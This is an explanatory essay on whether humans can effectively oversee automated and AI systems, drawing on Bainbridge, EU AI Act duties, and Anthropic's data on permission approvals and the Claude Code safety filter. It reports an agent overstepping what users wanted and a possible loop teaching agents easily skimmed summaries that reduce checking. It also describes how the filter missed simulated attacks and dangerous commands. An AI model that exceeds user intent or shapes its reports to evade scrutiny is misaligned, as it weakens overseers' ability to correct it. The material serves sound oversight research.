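If the loop carries over less than 100% of its error from one cycle to the next, the error levels off. At exactly 100% it grows steadily, and above 100% it grows faster each cycle. After ten cycles, the loop that will level off at 10 points and the one that will keep accelerating differ by only about six points. They could easily look alike in a short trial, especially with noisy data.

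Tying a loop to an outside source of information can reduce how much each round carries over to the next. Suppose bordeebook's program had given 30% of the weight to a fixed reference price of $100 and 70% to its usual multiple of profnath's price. Each round would then have carried over about 89% of the previous price instead of 127%, and bordeebook's price would have settled at about $268. The reference price needs a weight of more than about 21% for the price to settle. At 10%, each round would still have carried over 114%. For the same reason, a few crime reports from residents reduce the concentration of patrols much less than many reports do.

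A cap is simpler but does less. With a maximum price of $500, bordeebook's copy would have gone from $135 to the cap in six rounds and stayed there, which would still have been wrong but not absurd. A cap is more useful if reaching it also alerts someone, since a price that stays at its limit for a week probably means something has gone wrong.

A supervisor can also stabilise a loop without removing all of the error. Suppose the bank's model carries over 105% of its error at each retraining. If an officer removes 10% of the existing error before each retraining, the carry-over falls to 94.5% and the error levels off at about 18 points. Removing any share above 4.8% would eventually stop the growth. But if he corrects the error only before every tenth retraining, what he left behind grows by 63% between corrections, and he has to remove more than 39% of the error each time to keep it from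 growing without limit.

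## Can a human supervisor notice and correct errors in time?

A supervisor can keep a small error from growing only by noticing it and acting before it spreads. Automation makes this harder because it changes the supervisor's daily work.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person stood by for trouble. Designers who thought people unreliable automated everything they could and left the operator the tasks they didn't know how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over in an emergency.

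People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

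The machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, lending software that raised interest rates whenever defaults rose might keep profits level while the loans got worse. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge calls monitoring a decision-making computer "an impossible task". Even an attentive operator can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more factors, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why the operator's judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

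Emergencies are also difficult because operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner, just when something unusual has gone wrong. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get. Bainbridge concludes that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

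She based her argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, not a new experiment. Loan decisions can also usually wait a day. But one of her worries applies directly to the bank. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and their successors would not have that experience. An officer who judged loans for 15 years before the software arrived may supervise it well for a while, but his replacement may never have judged a loan without a software score.

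### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold. At the bank, an officer can be formally in charge of refusals and still fail any one of them:

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How the officer can lack it |
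|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the system or its effects | He clicks "stop", but the software has already sent the letter |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | He can stop any letter, but his screen shows only the score |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and follow through | He has the whole file, but it is his 300th that day and he no longer takes in what he reads |
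| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | He sees the mistake but lets it pass, because his bonus depends on how many files he closes |

The officer needs to know only enough to prevent the harm, which may be much less than a full understanding of the software. Self-control depends on the job as well as the person. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, even if the supervisor is conscientious.

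They argue that the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. This supports the complaint that organisations use powerless supervisors as scapegoats. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how supervisors saw themselves. After a drone crash, participants who had lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw themselves as less of a cause of the crash, than participants who had been able to choose.

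*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that supervisors are more likely to have good intentions when their work is motivating and satisfying, although designers can't rule out bad intentions. Monitoring is often demotivating and unsatisfying, and Bainbridge called it one of the worst types of job. Chiodo and colleagues say that a supervisor who can only let a system run or stop it may be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to intervene.

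### How much can one person check?

The four conditions don't cover how much work a supervisor can handle. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, 1% of them are harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action. Assume for now that the person never misjudges an action.

Checking every action takes 8 hours and 20 minutes for each hour of the agent's work, so keeping up would require nine people. A single supervisor would check only 120 actions in the first hour and would reach the agent's last action from that hour more than seven hours later.

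The alternative is to check only some actions, either at random or when an automated filter flags them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter of this kind. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and the filter blocks actions that look dangerous. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter missed 17%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A more cautious first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. With those rates, one hour of the agent's work looks like this:

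| What the supervisor checks | Checks | Time needed | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 8 h 20 min | 10 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 50 min | 1 |
| Cases flagged by the cautious filter | 93 | 47 min | 9.3 |
| Cases flagged by the full filter | 12 | 6 min | 8.3 |

The cautious filter takes about as much of the supervisor's time as random checks but catches nine times as many harmful actions. The full filter catches slightly fewer than the cautious one and leaves the supervisor 54 minutes of each hour free, but it misses 1.7 harmful actions an hour, or about 14 in an eight-hour day. If the supervisor spent the free time randomly checking unflagged actions, they would find only about three of the missed ones every two days. Those checks would still be worthwhile, because the supervisor could learn from them what kind of harm the filter misses.

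The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the test had only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if future harmful actions resemble the ones in the test.

Real supervisors also make mistakes, and they may make more when few of the actions they check are harmful. In the random sample, only one check in 100 finds a harmful action, compared with one in ten among cases flagged by the cautious filter and two in three with the full filter. The experiments on vigilance suggest that people would stay more alert with the full filter, though they might also start to trust every flag.

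### What users of AI agents do

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of actions if only 1% were harmful.

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, an outside firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

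Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with its own filter, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and they might have been more careful if they had been. Even so, 5% is very low for a safeguard that consists entirely of a person reading a command.

People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may be more alert because plans come up less often and matter more, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Many people avoid individual permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

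Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted about 9% of Claude's turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for when they need to intervene.

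That would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the data don't show that these users step in when it matters for safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

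### Do supervisors lose their skill?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. For example, developers may assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. People also get less practice at the task because the agent does it, so they become less able to recognise mistakes.

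Insufficient checking could create a feedback loop if the company trains the agent on its users' approvals. A tired supervisor might approve a vague plan because it reads well, when an alert one would reject it. If that approval counts as a success in training, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage people to check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment and describe the loop only as a potential one. Their evidence for declining skill comes from other people's studies, including developers' own accounts and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how well someone catches an agent's mistakes.

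Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues offer more direct evidence in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel, and counted how often experienced doctors working *without* the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

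The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI. If the later patients were healthier, or the doctors were busier, the rate could have dropped without any loss of skill. The doctors might also have come to rely on the AI and searched less thoroughly on days without it, as people classifying tissue samples may have done after researchers switched off the AI. It matters which explanation is right, because careful searching might return faster than a lost skill. A study could separate the effect of the AI from changes in patients or workload by randomly assigning doctors to months with or without AI, then testing everyone without it.

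One reply to these worries is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons adaptation might be difficult, but they don't show that it won't happen. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may be an early sign that some people are adapting.

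### What the EU requires, and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains how the Act divides responsibility for this oversight. Under Article 14, the *provider*, who develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to interpret, disregard and override its output. Under Article 26(2), the *deployer*, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

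Article 14 also requires the provider to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls only on the provider, although automation bias also depends on the supervisor and the workplace. For example, the software company can put a warning on the officer's screen, but the bank decides whether he handles 20 files a day or 80. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving automation bias often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not be enough either. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings reduced the errors people adopted from an AI but didn't eliminate them.

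An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 has delayed these high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a more basic objection to such rules. Green examined 41 policy documents and argued that people often can't do the supervising these policies expect of them. Requiring a human supervisor may then help to legitimise a faulty system, since an agency can point to the supervisor and keep using the software. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

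Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. They also describe a system that produces a short list of answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides by itself, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. Restricting the choice in this way made the final decisions more accurate on some tasks.

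That answers the claim that people can never contribute, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands about each particular system. The four conditions could help an organisation decide what to test. A bank could find out whether its officer's "stop" button works, what his screen shows him, and how many known errors he catches at the end of a shift. Permission requests in Claude Code would have done badly on the last test. That would be a reason to change how people supervise the agent, not necessarily to stop supervising it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

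### Fewer and better-timed checks

Evidence from Claude Code's users gives some support to asking people to check commands less often, since testers caught fewer dangerous ones after many requests. Checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid lowered performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

An agent can reduce the number of checks by finishing a sensible unit of work and then presenting all its changes together, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. This suits changes that the supervisor can still undo, provided errors don't grow too much between reviews. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand. In Anthropic's study of its public API, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At 1,000 actions an hour, that would mean eight checks, or four minutes' work at 30 seconds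 each. However, an AI model classified the actions, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

A check also needs to come when the supervisor knows enough to judge the work. The bank's officer could review a new lending rule before the software applies it to 5,000 applicants. That would probably be a better use of an hour than approving 120 of the resulting letters.

### Practice without AI

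Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She also pointed out that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene.

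Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise AI agents, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares it to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither work tests whether regular practice preserves the ability to catch an AI's mistakes. Practice also takes time and, where the AI is more accurate, leads to some wrong decisions. The bank could reduce these drawbacks by having the officer practice on old loans whose outcomes it knows. This would also give it a current estimate of his error rate, which it needs to decide which cases to pass to him.

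Planted errors can also serve as practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A bank might avoid this by telling its officer in advance that it plants errors and revealing each one right after his decision, so that he doesn't blame the model for them.

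### Independent review

Some errors are invisible to anyone who looks at one case at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore propose at least three layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real time, an officer corrects individual decisions. At the systemic layer, developers or analysts look at results over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. At the compliance layer, somebody enforces the law and the contracts. For example, an analyst could notice that refusals had risen from 20% to 29% over three retrainings, even if every letter the officer saw looked reasonable.

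Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but don't test how much the extra layers help. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provides a little evidence. Apollo inserted simulated attacks into records of real programming sessions and showed Anthropic some that Anthropic's filter had missed. After Anthropic improved the filter, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The filter caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Outsiders can therefore find correctable faults in an automated check, at least when its developer is willing to fix them. The reviewers of Robodebt also found serious faults, but they couldn't make the government stop the scheme.

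Independence also means the reviewer shouldn't gain from approving the output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the bank, the officer who reviews refusals shouldn't earn a bonus for closing files quickly.

### AI help for the supervisor

Of these remedies, AI assistance has the strongest results, since the filter caught 89% of the dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter. But users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

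But an automated check and a human supervisor may miss the same things. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the filter let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. If their refusals had been unrelated to the filter's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the human to the filter would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers didn't see the filter's verdict, so they weren't copying it. The commands the filter missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

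A supervisor who sees the AI's verdict first might add even less, because people tend to adopt an AI's errors. A second AI model from the same developer could also share the first one's weaknesses.

People are more likely to help when they know something the filter can't observe. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asked Claude to "clean up" some code might not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. The testers in the experiment had no project of their own to protect, but a real user could explain what they meant if asked directly.
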